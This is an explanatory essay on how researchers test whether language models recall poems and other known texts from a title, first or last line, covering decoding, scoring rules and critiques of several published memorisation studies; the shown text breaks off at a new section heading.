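# Testing Whether Language Models Recall a Known Text from Its Title, First Line or Last Line

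## How a test of recall from a fragment works

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Its developers train it on a very large collection of writing, adjusting its internal numbers (its weights) until it predicts that writing well. The model mostly learns general things, such as grammar, common facts and the style of a sonnet or a software licence, but it also memorises some specific texts. Given the opening of a famous poem, it may continue the poem word for word.

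Researchers test recall by giving a model a fragment of a known text, such as its title, first line or last line, and scoring how well the model continues, identifies or classifies the whole text. They have run such tests on poems, novels, exam questions and song lyrics. Whether a model can reproduce books and news articles matters in copyright suits. An exam question no longer measures a model's skill once the model has memorised it. Someone who quotes half a verse of Persian poetry may want the exact wording of the other half. The meaning of a result depends on how much the fragment reveals about the text and how the tester scores the answer.

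The example here is Shakespeare's Sonnet 18. It has fourteen lines, begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" and ends "So long lives this, and this gives life to thee."

### Predicting text one token at a time

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. "More" is usually one token, while "temperate" may be two. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software around the model picks one and adds it to the text, and the model computes again. Each prediction uses only the text before it, so after "Thou art more", the model predicts the next word from those three words and anything that precedes them, not from what comes later in the poem.

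The result depends heavily on how the next token is picked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after "Thou art more" the model gives "lovely" a probability of 0.60, "beautiful" 0.25 and "fair" 0.15. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token, so it always produces "lovely". Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it produces "lovely" about six times in ten. A setting called temperature, T, sharpens or flattens the distribution by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one. At T = 0.5, the probability of "lovely" rises to about 0.81, and as T approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities. With k = 2, "fair" drops out and the probability of "lovely" becomes 0.60/0.85, or about 0.71.

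Greedy decoding can miss a text that the model has memorized. Most early studies used it, and it has the advantage of giving the same answer each time. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) gave Pythia 12B, an openly available model, 50 tokens of a training text and compared its output with the next 50. Greedy decoding matched the original for 36 tokens. The correct 37th token was only the second likeliest, so greedy decoding chose a different one, and the rest of the output diverged from the original. If it had chosen the correct token, every later token of the original would have been the likeliest choice. Sampling from the 40 likeliest tokens at each step produces the whole passage 16.2% of the time.

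### Cue, target, response and scoring rule

Every test of this kind has a cue, which is the fragment the model receives, and a target, which is what the model must supply. It also specifies the kind of response the model must give and the rule for scoring it.

In a production test, the model must write the target. If the cue is the first line of Sonnet 18 and the target is the second, the correct answer is "Thou art more lovely and more temperate". In a recognition test, the model picks the target from several candidates, such as the true second line, the third line and a line from another sonnet. A blind guess succeeds one time in three with these candidates, but almost never in a production test. Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *GhazalBench*, gave models both tasks on Persian verse, and the models did much better at recognition. In a classification test, the model chooses a label for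 the text from a list, such as "sonnet" for Sonnet 18. Walsh, Preus and Antoniak (2024), in *Sonnet or Not, Bot?*, tested models this way on more than 20 poetic forms and formal elements.

The difficulty of each task depends on the cue. The Poetry Foundation heads *Sonnet 18* "Sonnet 18: Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?", which contains both the form and the entire first line. A model given that heading can name the form or supply the first line by copying from the cue, but asking for the second line still tests recall. Because many poets name the form in the title, Walsh and colleagues ran their prompts both with and without titles, and reported how many poems name their own form.

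The first line does not state the poem's form, and its meter, iambic pentameter, is also common outside sonnets. A model that answers "sonnet" has either identified the poem or made a reasonable guess from the style, and we cannot tell which from a single answer. For a production test, the first line is the most natural of the three cues because the target text comes directly after it, as it did in training.

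The last line sounds like an ending, and a reader who knew the form might suspect a closing couplet. Nothing follows it in the poem, so a tester who uses it as a cue has to ask for the title, the form, or the line before, "So long as men can breathe or eyes can see". Asking for that line reverses the order in which the model learned the text, because it comes before the cue in almost any copy of the poem.

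A score depends on the whole extraction procedure, not only on the model. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) lists five components of such a procedure: the model, the method for picking tokens, the rule for choosing prompts, the score, and the rule for deciding when a score supports a claim of memorisation. Changing any of them can change whether a poem counts as recalled.

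### Memorisation, structural recall and extraction

A model has memorised a training text verbatim when it has stored enough about the text to make its exact wording unusually probable. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, offer lawyers a definition under which a model has memorised a piece of training data if someone could reconstruct from the model an exact or nearly exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece. On their account, this happens during training, and the text is in the model even if no user ever prompts for it. Extraction means getting a memorised text to appear in the output by prompting. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes extraction, which is a fact about a model's outputs, from memorisation, which is a fact about the model itself.

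Structural recall is knowledge of a text's form, order or identity, whether or not the model can produce its wording. A model might correctly report that Shakespeare wrote Sonnet 18, that the poem has three quatrains and a couplet, and that it rhymes ABAB CDCD EFEF GG, but still garble the sixth line. This knowledge would be enough to pass a classification test and perhaps a recognition test.

A model can sometimes produce the correct wording without having stored a copy of the text. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) sorts reproduced sequences by their likely origin. Models recite text that occurred many times in training (the study's cut-off is six copies), reconstruct text that follows a simple pattern, such as a run of increasing numbers, and recollect some text that fits neither description. A model can reconstruct a sequence perfectly even if the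 sequence never appeared in its training data. Sonnet 18 is an obvious candidate for recitation. Its metre and rhyme scheme narrow the choice of words, but not nearly enough to determine them.

A model may fail to reproduce a memorised text for several reasons, the simplest being that the cue is too short. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) call a string extractable with k tokens of context if the model produces it by greedy decoding when given a k-token passage that precedes it in the training data. For example, if the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789", the number is extractable if the model produces it when given the first four words. In a sample weighted towards duplicated text, a model with 6 billion parameters completed 33% of sequences from 50 tokens of context and 65% from 450. A title or a line of verse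 is usually much shorter than 50 tokens, so tests with such cues probably recover less of what a model has memorised.

Post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, adds another obstacle. A base model continues whatever text it receives, but an assistant may respond to a bare line of verse with a comment or a new poem. Its developer may also have trained it to refuse long quotations or added a filter to its output. The text may therefore still be in the weights even if the assistant doesn't reproduce it.

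### Scoring an answer in words

Suppose a tester gives a model the first line of Sonnet 18, asks "what is the second line?", and marks the answer against the Poetry Foundation's text, "Thou art more lovely and more temperate:". One answer might have every word right but end with a full stop instead of a colon. Another might keep the colon but have "comely" in place of "lovely".

| Answer | Exact match | Shared five-word run | Edit distance ÷ length |
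|---|---|---|---|
| "…lovely…", full stop | No | Yes (7 words) | 1/40 = 0.025 |
| "…comely…", colon | No | No (3 words at most) | 2/40 = 0.05 |

Exact match requires every character to agree, so both answers fail. The answer with the full stop should pass, because the Academy of American Poets prints a full stop there in its text of *Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?*, and so does The Folger Shakespeare's *Introduction to the Sonnets*. Later in the poem, the Academy has "wand'rest" where the Poetry Foundation has "wander'st", so a model could recite one edition perfectly and fail against the other.

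The five-word rule accepts an answer that shares any five consecutive words with the original. The answer with "comely" fails because that word leaves only two runs of three matching words. The rule suits longer targets better, since one wrong word in five lines rarely makes an answer fail. Walsh and colleagues used it when they asked GPT-4 for the next five lines of a poem, and it agreed with their hand annotations of 300 poems 97% of the time.

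Five words can also be too few to show memorisation. Cooper gives the example "two cups on the table", which a good model might write in any kitchen scene without having memorised a particular novel. Extraction research usually requires at least 50 tokens, roughly 37 words. In Sonnet 18, the 37 words after the first line run into the sixth line. By that standard, a correct second line proves little on its own, although a model is much less likely to write "Thou art more lovely and more temperate" by chance than "two cups on the table".

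Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. Dividing it by the length of the original gives the share of the text that needs correcting. The second line has 40 characters, counting spaces and the colon. The full stop counts as one substitution, and "comely" counts as two because only its first and third letters differ from those of "lovely".

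The tester still has to choose a cut-off, and published choices vary widely. Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh count a verse as an exact match if it is off by at most one character for verses under 40 characters, two for verses of 40 to 79, and three for longer ones. A verse that exceeds these limits is a partial match if its ratio is 0.2 or less. Under these rules, "comely" would be an exact match in the sonnet if the colon counts as a character. Without the colon, the line has 39 characters, so only one wrong character is allowed and the same answer would be a partial match.

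D'Souza and Mimno (2023), in *The Chatbot and the Canon*, scored whole poems and accepted an edit distance of up to 30% of the poem's length. They set this limit after checking the outputs by hand, so that variant editions and punctuation would not count against a model. Sonnet 18 has a little over 600 characters, so the rule would allow around 180 characters of error, or about four lines. That is reasonable for deciding whether a model is familiar with a poem, but a pass does not show that the model has memorised every line word for word.

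A test that counts only exact matches can miss memorised text. In *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) found up to twice as much memorised text when they measured approximate overlap instead. They also warned that a human judge might not accept all of the extra cases.

### Scoring a label

Classification tests need different arithmetic. Imagine 100 poems, of which 20 are sonnets, and a model that labels each one.

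| | Model answers "sonnet" | Model answers another form | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnets | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Other poems | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

Precision is the share of the model's "sonnet" answers that are right: 15/25 = 0.60. Recall, here a technical term with no connection to memory, is the share of the actual sonnets that the model finds: 15/20 = 0.75. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

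F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 0.67

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a model cannot score well by answering "sonnet" to everything. Simple accuracy would be misleading here. The model in the table correctly classifies 85 out of 100 poems as sonnets or non-sonnets, but a model that never answered "sonnet" would have an F1 score of 0 for sonnets and still classify 80 correctly.

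### Generation probability

A tester with access to the model's token probabilities can measure the target directly, without waiting for the model to write it. The generation probability of a target of n tokens is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the cue and the target tokens before it:

P(target | cue) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If a model assigns each token of the target a probability of 0.9, sampling reproduces a ten-token target with probability 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 and a fifty-token target with probability 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005, or about 1 in 200. Greedy decoding would hide this difference by reproducing both targets every time, because a token with probability 0.9 is always the most likely one.

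Because the product shrinks so fast, even a modest value for a long target is notable. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) counts a 50-token target as extracted if its probability is at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 0.87 per token. For one quotation from *The Great Gatsby*, the 30-billion-parameter version of Meta's first LLaMA model reached 35.2%, so a user sampling from it would need about three attempts on average to get the quotation. Calculating this probability takes a single pass of the real text through the model.

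If one attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For the Pythia passage that greedy decoding missed, p was 0.162, so ten attempts have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once.

### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is a text that the test counts as memorised when it was not. In Cooper's example, a user types "Repeat after me", followed by the opening sentence of the first Harry Potter novel, and the chatbot repeats the sentence. The output matches the book exactly, but the model only had to copy the prompt, so the match is no evidence of memorisation. Asking for the first line of Sonnet 18 has the same flaw if the prompt gives a title that contains the line. Predictable wording can also produce a match, so careful testers run the same procedure on control texts that the model cannot have seen.

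A false negative is a memorised text that the test fails to reveal. D'Souza and Mimno gave PaLM, a Google model, the first line of a Langston Hughes poem, "I, too, sing America." PaLM continued with an invented poem about amber waves of grain and purple mountains. They then asked it to retrieve the Langston Hughes poem that begins with that line, and it returned the correct poem. A tester who had used only the first line would have concluded that PaLM had not memorised the poem.

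## Naming a poem's form from its title, first line or last line

Asking a model for a poem's form is a simple way to test whether it recalls the poem's structure, since the answer is one word and the model doesn't have to quote the poem. Walsh and colleagues tested six models this way in 2024 on more than 4,100 poems. They tried four cues: the full text of the poem, its title and author, its first line, and its last line.

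The models were good at identifying sonnets even when given only a single line. This is weaker evidence of memory than it looks, mainly because most of the fixed-form poems in the test were sonnets.

The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, a Claude 3 model from Anthropic, Mixtral 8x22B from Mistral and Llama 3 from Meta. All six are now several generations old, so their scores don't show how well current models perform. Newer models' scores would be difficult to interpret for the same reasons.

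### The poems and their labels

Most of the poems came from the websites of the Poetry Foundation and the Academy of American Poets, where people had tagged them by form. Walsh and colleagues sorted the tags into three groups. Fixed forms follow a pattern of length, metre, rhyme or repetition. Formal elements are components such as the couplet and blank verse. Unfixed forms depend on subject or manner. An elegy, for example, mourns a loss.

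The title and one-line cues are most interesting for the fixed forms, of which there were eight: ballad, ghazal, haiku, limerick, pantoum, sestina, sonnet and villanelle. Five of them matter most here:

- A sonnet has fourteen lines, usually in iambic pentameter and usually with a set rhyme scheme.
- A villanelle has nineteen lines, in five stanzas of three lines and one of four. The first and third lines return alternately at the ends of the later stanzas, and both close the poem. Dylan Thomas's "Do not go gentle into that good night" is the best-known example in English.
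- A sestina has six stanzas of six lines and a final stanza of three. The same six words end the lines of every full stanza, in a changing order. If the first stanza's end-words are ABCDEF, the second stanza's are FAEBDC.
- A pantoum is a chain of four-line stanzas. The second and fourth lines of each stanza become the first and third lines of the next.
- A haiku in English often has three unrhymed lines of five, seven and five syllables, though many poets ignore the count.

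Experts do not always agree with these labels. In a small preliminary study, Walsh and colleagues showed four poems to 15 literary scholars. Two thirds recognised John Crowe Ransom's "Piazza Piece" as a sonnet, and 53% called Robert Browning's "Prospice" a ballad, as the websites do. Only 40% identified a poem by Natalie Diaz as a pantoum. A third accepted the haiku tag on Matthew Rohrer's "Poem Written with Buson", which has thirteen lines. A model's answer may therefore differ from the label but match the judgement of some experts.

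### What the models had to do

For the fixed forms, the prompt listed the names of all eight and included a statement that experts had tagged every poem with one of them. The model had to pick one and give a written rationale, a one-word summary of the reason and a confidence score from 0 to 1. For a limerick about an old man of Thermopylae, GPT-4 answered "limerick", with "rhyme" as the reason and a confidence score of 0.98.

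Naming a poem's form from its full text tests reading, because a model can identify Sonnet 18 as a sonnet from its fourteen lines and closing couplet even if it has never seen the poem. A single line doesn't show a poem's length or rhyme scheme, so a correct answer must come from recall, a hint in the line or a guess.

The prompt also did not allow "I can't tell" as an answer, so a model with no idea still had to name a form. "Sonnet" is an obvious default because it is probably the most famous of the eight forms, came first in the list, and was one of two examples of the required answer format.

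### Always answering "sonnet"

Walsh and colleagues report F1 scores of at least 0.85 for sonnets from the title and author alone, and at least 0.70 from a single line. To judge these scores, we need to know what a model could score without using the cue.

The following calculation is not in the paper, but it needs only the paper's counts. The two websites supplied 1,192 fixed-form poems, and 856 of them were sonnets. Suppose a model answers "sonnet" every time. It finds every sonnet, so its recall is 1. Its precision is the share of sonnets in the set:

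precision = 856 ÷ 1,192 ≈ 0.72

F1 = 2 × 0.72 × 1 ÷ (0.72 + 1) ≈ 0.84

A program that ignores the poem therefore almost matches the 0.85 reported for titles and easily beats the 0.70 reported for single lines.

The chart of these scores does not specify its sample, but it very likely covers only the poems from the two websites. Walsh and colleagues charted the print-book poems separately, and their companion charts for the other groups of forms specify the websites. If this chart did include the print-book poems, the constant answer would score about 0.75, still above 0.70.

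A model that scores below this baseline may still have learned something from the line. It could score 0.70 by identifying 54% of the sonnets and never calling any other poem a sonnet. It could also score 0.70 by ignoring the line and answering "sonnet" at random for 68% of the poems. Precision and recall would distinguish these two cases, but the charts for the short cues show only F1.

The rarer forms make a much better test, because a high score from one line would be hard to get by always giving the same answer. There were 63 villanelles, so a model that always answered "villanelle" would have an F1 score of 0.10 for that form. The same approach would score 0.07 for sestinas and 0.04 for pantoums.

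### What a title or a line gives away

More than 40% of the sonnets have the word "sonnet" in their titles. A program that only searched for that word would have a recall of about 0.40 and a precision near 1, for an F1 score of about 0.57.

A model could reach the reported F1 score of 0.85 for sonnets by answering "sonnet" unless the title names another form, as Ezra Pound's "Sestina: Altaforte" does. The websites supplied 336 fixed-form poems that were not sonnets, and the model would need to exclude only 34 of them this way.

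The author's name also helps a model identify the form. A model that associates Shakespeare with sonnets can label Sonnet 18 correctly from this knowledge of the poet, without recalling anything about the poem itself.

Walsh and colleagues kept titles that reveal a poem's form because readers treat the title as part of the poem. This is sensible for testing what models can do with poetry, but it makes the title a poor cue for testing memory unless the tester removes the poems with revealing titles or scores them separately.

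A first or last line usually reveals less than a title, but it can still show the metre and the period. Claude McKay's sonnet "America" begins "Although she feeds me bread of bitterness", which is regular iambic pentameter. The line is too long for a typical haiku and has the wrong rhythm for a limerick, and ballads tend to use shorter lines. Of the remaining forms, the sonnet is by far the most common in English, so a well-read person who had never seen the poem would probably guess correctly.

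A poem's word choice also seems to carry some information about its form. Walsh and colleagues trained a simple baseline classifier that used only the words in each poem, weighted by how distinctive they were, and ignored their order. Choosing among eleven forms, it had an F1 score of 0.42 for sonnets. A version of RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, reached 0.58 after training on the same task. Both systems used whole poems, so these scores do not measure how much a single line reveals.

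The same hints would mislead a model about some other forms. "Do not go gentle into that good night" has ten syllables and could easily open a sonnet, and nothing in it shows that the line will return three more times. A model that answers "villanelle" has most likely recognised the poem. The same is true of a sestina, because its pattern of end-words runs across six stanzas and no single line can show it. Correct answers for these forms are much better evidence of structural recall than correct answers for sonnets.

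### Checking whether GPT-4 had memorised the wording

Walsh and colleagues also ran a production test, adapted from D'Souza and Mimno's work on reciting poems. They gave GPT-4 the title, the author and the first line, asked for the next five lines, and scored the output by the five-word rule. By that measure, GPT-4 had memorised 41% of the poems.

The rule agreed with hand annotations for 97% of 300 random poems, so the overall figure is probably close to what a human judge would find from the same outputs. The standard is still loose, since a poem passes if GPT-4 gets part of one line right. A match also doesn't prove that the poem itself was in the training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) showed in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* that definitions of training-data membership based on shared word runs are easy to game.

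Poems that repeat their first line are a problem for this test because a model can match them by copying the prompt. In a villanelle, the first line returns as the sixth, so it is one of the five lines GPT-4 has to supply. A model that only repeated "Do not go gentle into that good night" would produce eight correct words in a row and pass. In "Piazza Piece", the first line returns as the eighth, so a copy would match the full poem even though the repeated line falls outside the next five.

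The problem would affect more poems if the comparison included the first line. Chatbots often repeat the line they are given before continuing, so any poem with a first line of five words or more could then pass just because the chatbot repeated that line. Walsh and colleagues describe comparing the output with "the original poem text", and in the notes to their code they describe the method as overlap between the true poems and GPT-4's continuations. Neither description mentions removing the first line, so the comparison may have included it.

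The hand check limits how much this could matter overall, because many echoes would have lowered the agreement. But it is weak evidence about villanelles, which make up less than 2% of the poems from the websites, so a random sample of 300 would contain about five. A simple fix would be to delete every copy of the first line from both the output and the original before looking for a match.

### Searching an open training corpus

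Walsh and colleagues looked for the poems in training data as well as in model output. OpenAI does not disclose what it trained GPT-4 on, so they searched Dolma, an open collection of three trillion tokens of web pages, books, code, academic papers and other English text.

They split each poem into lines and searched for each line as an exact string. They skipped lines of fewer than four words, because these would turn up in unrelated text, and cut long lines at 20 words. The search found no lines from 57% of the poems. When it found one line of a poem, it usually found the rest somewhere in the corpus too.

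GitHub, a site for sharing software, had lines from 740 poems, more than any other domain. Reddit had 733, Google Books 545 and the Academy's own website 256. People copy short poems into forum posts, study guides and collections of quotations, whereas a novel mostly circulates as a whole book. A model may therefore have seen a poem many times, even if its developer never deliberately collected poetry.

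Of the poems that GPT-4 had memorised, 46% were in Dolma. Walsh and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's training data contained more poetry than Dolma does. If their percentages all refer to the same set of poems, we can go a step further and fill in the whole table:

| | Found in Dolma | Not found in Dolma | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised by GPT-4 | 19% | 22% | 41% |
| Not memorised | 24% | 35% | 59% |
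| Total | 43% | 57% | 100% |

GPT-4 had memorised about 44% of the poems in Dolma (19 out of 43) and about 39% of those not in it (22 out of 57). The difference is small, so knowing whether a poem is in Dolma barely helps predict whether GPT-4 could continue it.

It would be odd if half the poems that GPT-4 had memorised were missing from so large a sample of the web. Exact search may have missed some of them, since it can fail when an edition spells or punctuates a line differently. Some poems may also have passed the five-word rule without being memorised. For either reason, "not found in Dolma" is weak evidence that a model never saw a poem.

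### Whether memorisation improves the labels

If models name a poem's form correctly because they remember the poem, they should do worse on poems they have not memorised. Walsh and colleagues tested this by scoring models separately on memorised and unmemorised poems. They gave the models the full text of each poem, so the comparison shows whether memorisation helps when the whole poem is already in the prompt.

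GPT-4 did well on the rarer forms even when it had not memorised the poems' wording. The first score column below gives the constant-answer baseline for all 1,192 website poems. The second and third give GPT-4's F1 scores on the poems it had not memorised and on the poems absent from Dolma.

| Form | Constant answer | GPT-4, not memorised | GPT-4, not found in Dolma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 0.08 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
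| Villanelle | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Sestina | 0.07 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Pantoum | 0.04 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

The shares of each form differ somewhat between the groups, but far too little to explain these gaps. GPT-4 could evidently recognise a sestina by reading it, but older and weaker models often could not. Of the sestinas that GPT-4 had not memorised, GPT-3.5 identified only 11%, with an F1 score of 0.20.

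The recall figures for all six models are consistent with 36 of the 41 sestinas on the two websites being unmemorised, which would leave only five in the memorised group. Comparing five poems with 36 cannot show much about the effect of memory.

There were enough sonnets for a proper comparison, but some of the sonnet scores in the October 2024 preprint contradict each other. GPT-4o has an F1 score of 0.94 for all sonnets, but scores of 0.62 and 0.87 for the two groups when the sonnets are split by memorisation. If each sonnet belongs to one of the two groups, the overall score must lie between the two group scores. At least one of these scores must be wrong or refer to different poems, so we cannot use them to judge whether memorisation helped.

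To reduce the influence of memory, Walsh and colleagues also digitised poems from print books that had no obvious e-book edition and did not appear in major digital libraries. These books included Clark Coolidge's *88 Sonnets* and Fred Cogswell's *Meditations: 50 Sestinas*. The researchers saw no major differences in performance between these poems and those from the websites or popular training datasets.

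Sonnets also make up a smaller share of the print poems. Only 40 of the 311 fixed-form poems from books were sonnets, so always answering "sonnet" would score just 0.23. A high score from a single line would therefore mean much more here than for the poems from websites. It would also be harder to attribute to memory, because the models are less likely to have seen these poems. The most natural explanation would be that the line itself gives a good hint about the form.

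The books are imperfect controls. A poem in an anthology may also be on a website, even if the anthology has never been digitised. A model that has seen a library catalogue could also connect Cogswell with sestinas without having read any of them.

In the published version, Walsh and colleagues conclude that memorisation and presence in training data may improve performance, but call the results "inconclusive". That seems right. GPT-4 could label many poems whose wording it could not continue, but the evidence does not show how much memory contributed when the model had only a title or a line.

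### Knowing a form and knowing a poem

A model can follow the rules of the villanelle without being able to identify a particular poem as one. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?*, Walsh, Preus and Gronski (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each write 120 poems in each of 24 forms and styles, and found that the models often followed the rules. All but a few of GPT-4's sonnets had fourteen lines, and its villanelles and sestinas had the correct median lengths of 19 and 39 lines. Limericks had a median of 25 lines instead of five, because the models tended to string several together.

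This kind of general knowledge is enough to explain GPT-4's success with full texts. Showing that a model recalls a particular poem's form requires cues that do not display that form. Titles, first lines and last lines were good cues for that reason, but sonnets were the least informative poems to report results for.

Newer poetry benchmarks test other abilities. *POEMetric*, presented at ICLR 2026, has 30 models write poems in a given form and on a given theme, and compares them with 203 human poems. Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh note that earlier benchmarks, including the one on poetic form, did not systematically examine how models' access to canonical verse depends on the cue. Their own test varies the cue, but models must give the wording of the verse rather than its form.

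A stronger test of structural recall could use the materials that Walsh and colleagues assembled. It would take equal numbers of sonnets, villanelles, sestinas and pantoums, drop any whose title names the form, and give the model only the first line. It would allow "don't know" as an answer and report precision and recall for each form. It would also need control texts, which would be new poems in the same forms written after the model's training ended. If the model labelled the famous villanelles correctly but mislabelled the new ones as sonnets, memory would be the best explanation. If it did equally well on both, the first lines themselves must reveal the form.

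Splitting the famous poems by whether the model can recite them would not replace these controls. A model may have memorized that a poem is a villanelle but almost none of its words, so the poems it cannot recite may still include some whose form it has memorized.

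## Reciting a poem from its title or first line

Reciting a whole poem is a harder test than naming its form because the model has to supply the words. In an early test in 2023, D'Souza and Mimno asked four models for 240 poems. ChatGPT did best, returning about 30% of the poems when asked for them by title or first line, but only 11% when the prompt was the first line alone.

These counts are best read as minimums because ChatGPT's answers to the same request changed within a day, and it sometimes refused to quote a poem that it recited on another attempt.

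The corpus had four poems by each of 60 poets who published in the United States between the 18th and 21st centuries. D'Souza and Mimno chose poets from a range of periods, genders and ethnic backgrounds, including famous ones such as Emily Dickinson and less familiar ones such as Joel Barlow. Every poet had a Wikipedia page and at least four poems online. They tested ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5), Google's PaLM, Pythia 12B and GPT-2. All four models are long out of date, but testers of newer models face the same measurement problems.

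### Three ways of asking

The first prompt began "Can you please retrieve the full text of the poem" and gave the title and poet. The second made the same request but gave the first line instead of the title. The third contained only the first line. The table shows how many of the 240 poems each model returned.

| Prompt | ChatGPT | PaLM | Pythia 12B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request with title and poet | 71 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
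| Request with first line and poet | 72 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| First line alone | 26 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Requests worked equally well with a title or a first line. Giving the first line without a request cut ChatGPT's total by almost two thirds. But that prompt also left out the poet's name, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop came from each omission. A fourth prompt, with the first line and the poet's name but no request, would have separated the two effects.

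PaLM recited Langston Hughes's "I, Too" on request but made up a different poem when given only the first line. That poem's amber waves and purple mountains come from "America the Beautiful", so PaLM had switched from one famous text about America to another. The prompt did not specify whether the user wanted Hughes's poem or new verse in the same spirit.

Pythia and GPT-2 were not trained to follow requests, so the first line alone was the prompt best suited to them. When the researchers asked for Dickinson's "Hope", Pythia kept repeating one sentence, and GPT-2 wrote about a poet called Robert Wolfe. Their scores of zero with the first line alone are more informative than their failures on requests, but they don't show that the models had memorised no poetry. One line is a short cue, and a model had to produce most of the poem to score above zero.

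### What counts as a recited poem

D'Souza and Mimno set the limit on edit distance at 30% to allow for variant editions, but a model could leave out a fifth of a poem and still pass if it got the rest right.

Under this rule, every missing character counts as one edit, so an output shorter than 70% of the poem fails, however accurate it is. For example, a model that recited the first half of Allen Ginsberg's "Howl" perfectly would count as not having memorised it.

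The rule could also fail a perfect recitation of a very short poem. William Carlos Williams's "The Red Wheelbarrow" has fewer than 100 characters, so the rule allows fewer than 30 errors. The published formula compares the poem with the model's whole output, so a polite opening such as "Certainly! Here's the full text of the poem" would add 43 errors unless the researchers removed it first.

A small test on Walt Whitman shows that an invented poem is very unlikely to pass. In *Bits of Grass*, Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues (2023) picked ten of Whitman's poems at random and asked three OpenAI models for each one by title, five times. They then averaged the similarity between the output and the original, based on edit distance. The table gives five of the poems and the average for all ten.

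| Poem | text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5-turbo (ChatGPT) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The World Below the Brine | 28% | 99% | 99% |
| Spirit Whose Work Is Done | 25% | 96% | 21% |
| Eidólons | 15% | 14% | 94% |
| Italian Music in Dakota | 24% | 0% | 82% |
| By Broad Potomac's Shore | 25% | 24% | 24% |
| Average of all ten | 24% | 58% | 73% |

The oldest model, text-davinci-003, never correctly retrieved even a fragment of a poem. Its output still averaged 24% similarity, probably because the text it made up used similar vocabulary to Whitman's. A model can therefore score about 24% without recalling anything. D'Souza and Mimno's rule required at least 70%, which is far above that level if the two studies measured similarity in the same way.

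The averages for the other two models are harder to interpret. GPT-4 scored 15 points higher than ChatGPT overall, but each averaged above 90% on five of the ten poems. Most of GPT-4's lead came from three poems on which it averaged between about 50% and 82%. An average of 82% could mean four near-perfect recitations and one failure, or five recitations that each got nearly a fifth of the text wrong. In the first case, GPT-4 would have memorised the poem but not always produced it. In the second, it would have memorised the poem imperfectly. Scores for each run would show which happened.

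The 0% for "Italian Music in Dakota" is also odd. In all five attempts, ChatGPT replied that Whitman had written no poem with that title, and Sawicki and colleagues recorded a zero. An invented poem would have scored about 24%, so this measure gives a model a higher score for making up a poem than for denying that the real one exists.

### Which poets ChatGPT had memorised

D'Souza and Mimno also asked which kinds of poets' work ChatGPT was most likely to have memorised. They recorded each poet's century, gender, race or ethnicity and length of Wikipedia page, and noted which of five editions of *The Norton Anthology of Poetry*, a standard textbook, included the poet. They then used regression to estimate how strongly each feature predicted memorisation while allowing for the others.

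Inclusion in the 1983 Norton was the best predictor of recall, followed by the length of the Wikipedia page. If the model was linear, as the published standard errors suggest, inclusion raised the predicted chance of recall by about 50 percentage points, and an extra 100,000 characters on the Wikipedia page raised it by about 25 points. Century, race and gender were not statistically significant.

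The data support the Norton result better than the Wikipedia one. The published p-values match a regression that treats the 240 poems as independent, but every feature describes the poet, and there were only 60 poets. If ChatGPT tends to recall either most of a poet's work or none of it, four poems by the same poet provide much less evidence than four poems by different poets.

We can gauge how much this matters with a worst case that is not in the paper. If ChatGPT always recited either all four of a poet's poems or none, the data would contain only 60 independent observations, and the true standard errors would be about twice the published ones. An estimate usually has to be about two standard errors from zero to count as significant. The estimate for Norton inclusion would drop from 7.2 standard errors to 3.6 and still be significant, but the estimate for Wikipedia length would drop from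 2.6 to 1.3 and would not. The true standard errors are probably somewhere between the published ones and this worst case, since ChatGPT could recite some of Whitman's poems and not others.

D'Souza and Mimno found that the 1983 Norton predicted recall better than later editions did, and they suggest that ChatGPT's canon is therefore slightly dated. This is a much weaker finding because the 2005 edition shares 95% of the tested content with the 1983 one, so comparing them depends on about three poets.

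The results for race and gender don't rule out bias in ChatGPT's recall. With so few poets, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The regression also compares poets with the same Norton status. If the anthology's editors favoured some groups, ChatGPT could have inherited that preference, and it would appear in the regression as an effect of being in the anthology.

The study also does not show that ChatGPT learned the poems from the anthology. Teachers, students and websites copy poems by poets who appear in textbooks, and ChatGPT's recall may depend on the number of copies. *Speak, Memory* (Chang, Cramer and colleagues, 2023) found that OpenAI's models had memorised books better when passages from them appeared more often on the web. Counting the online copies of each poem would test this directly. It might also explain why a model recites one poem by Poe but not another,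 which Norton inclusion cannot explain because it is the same for all four.

### Poems with a known number of exposures

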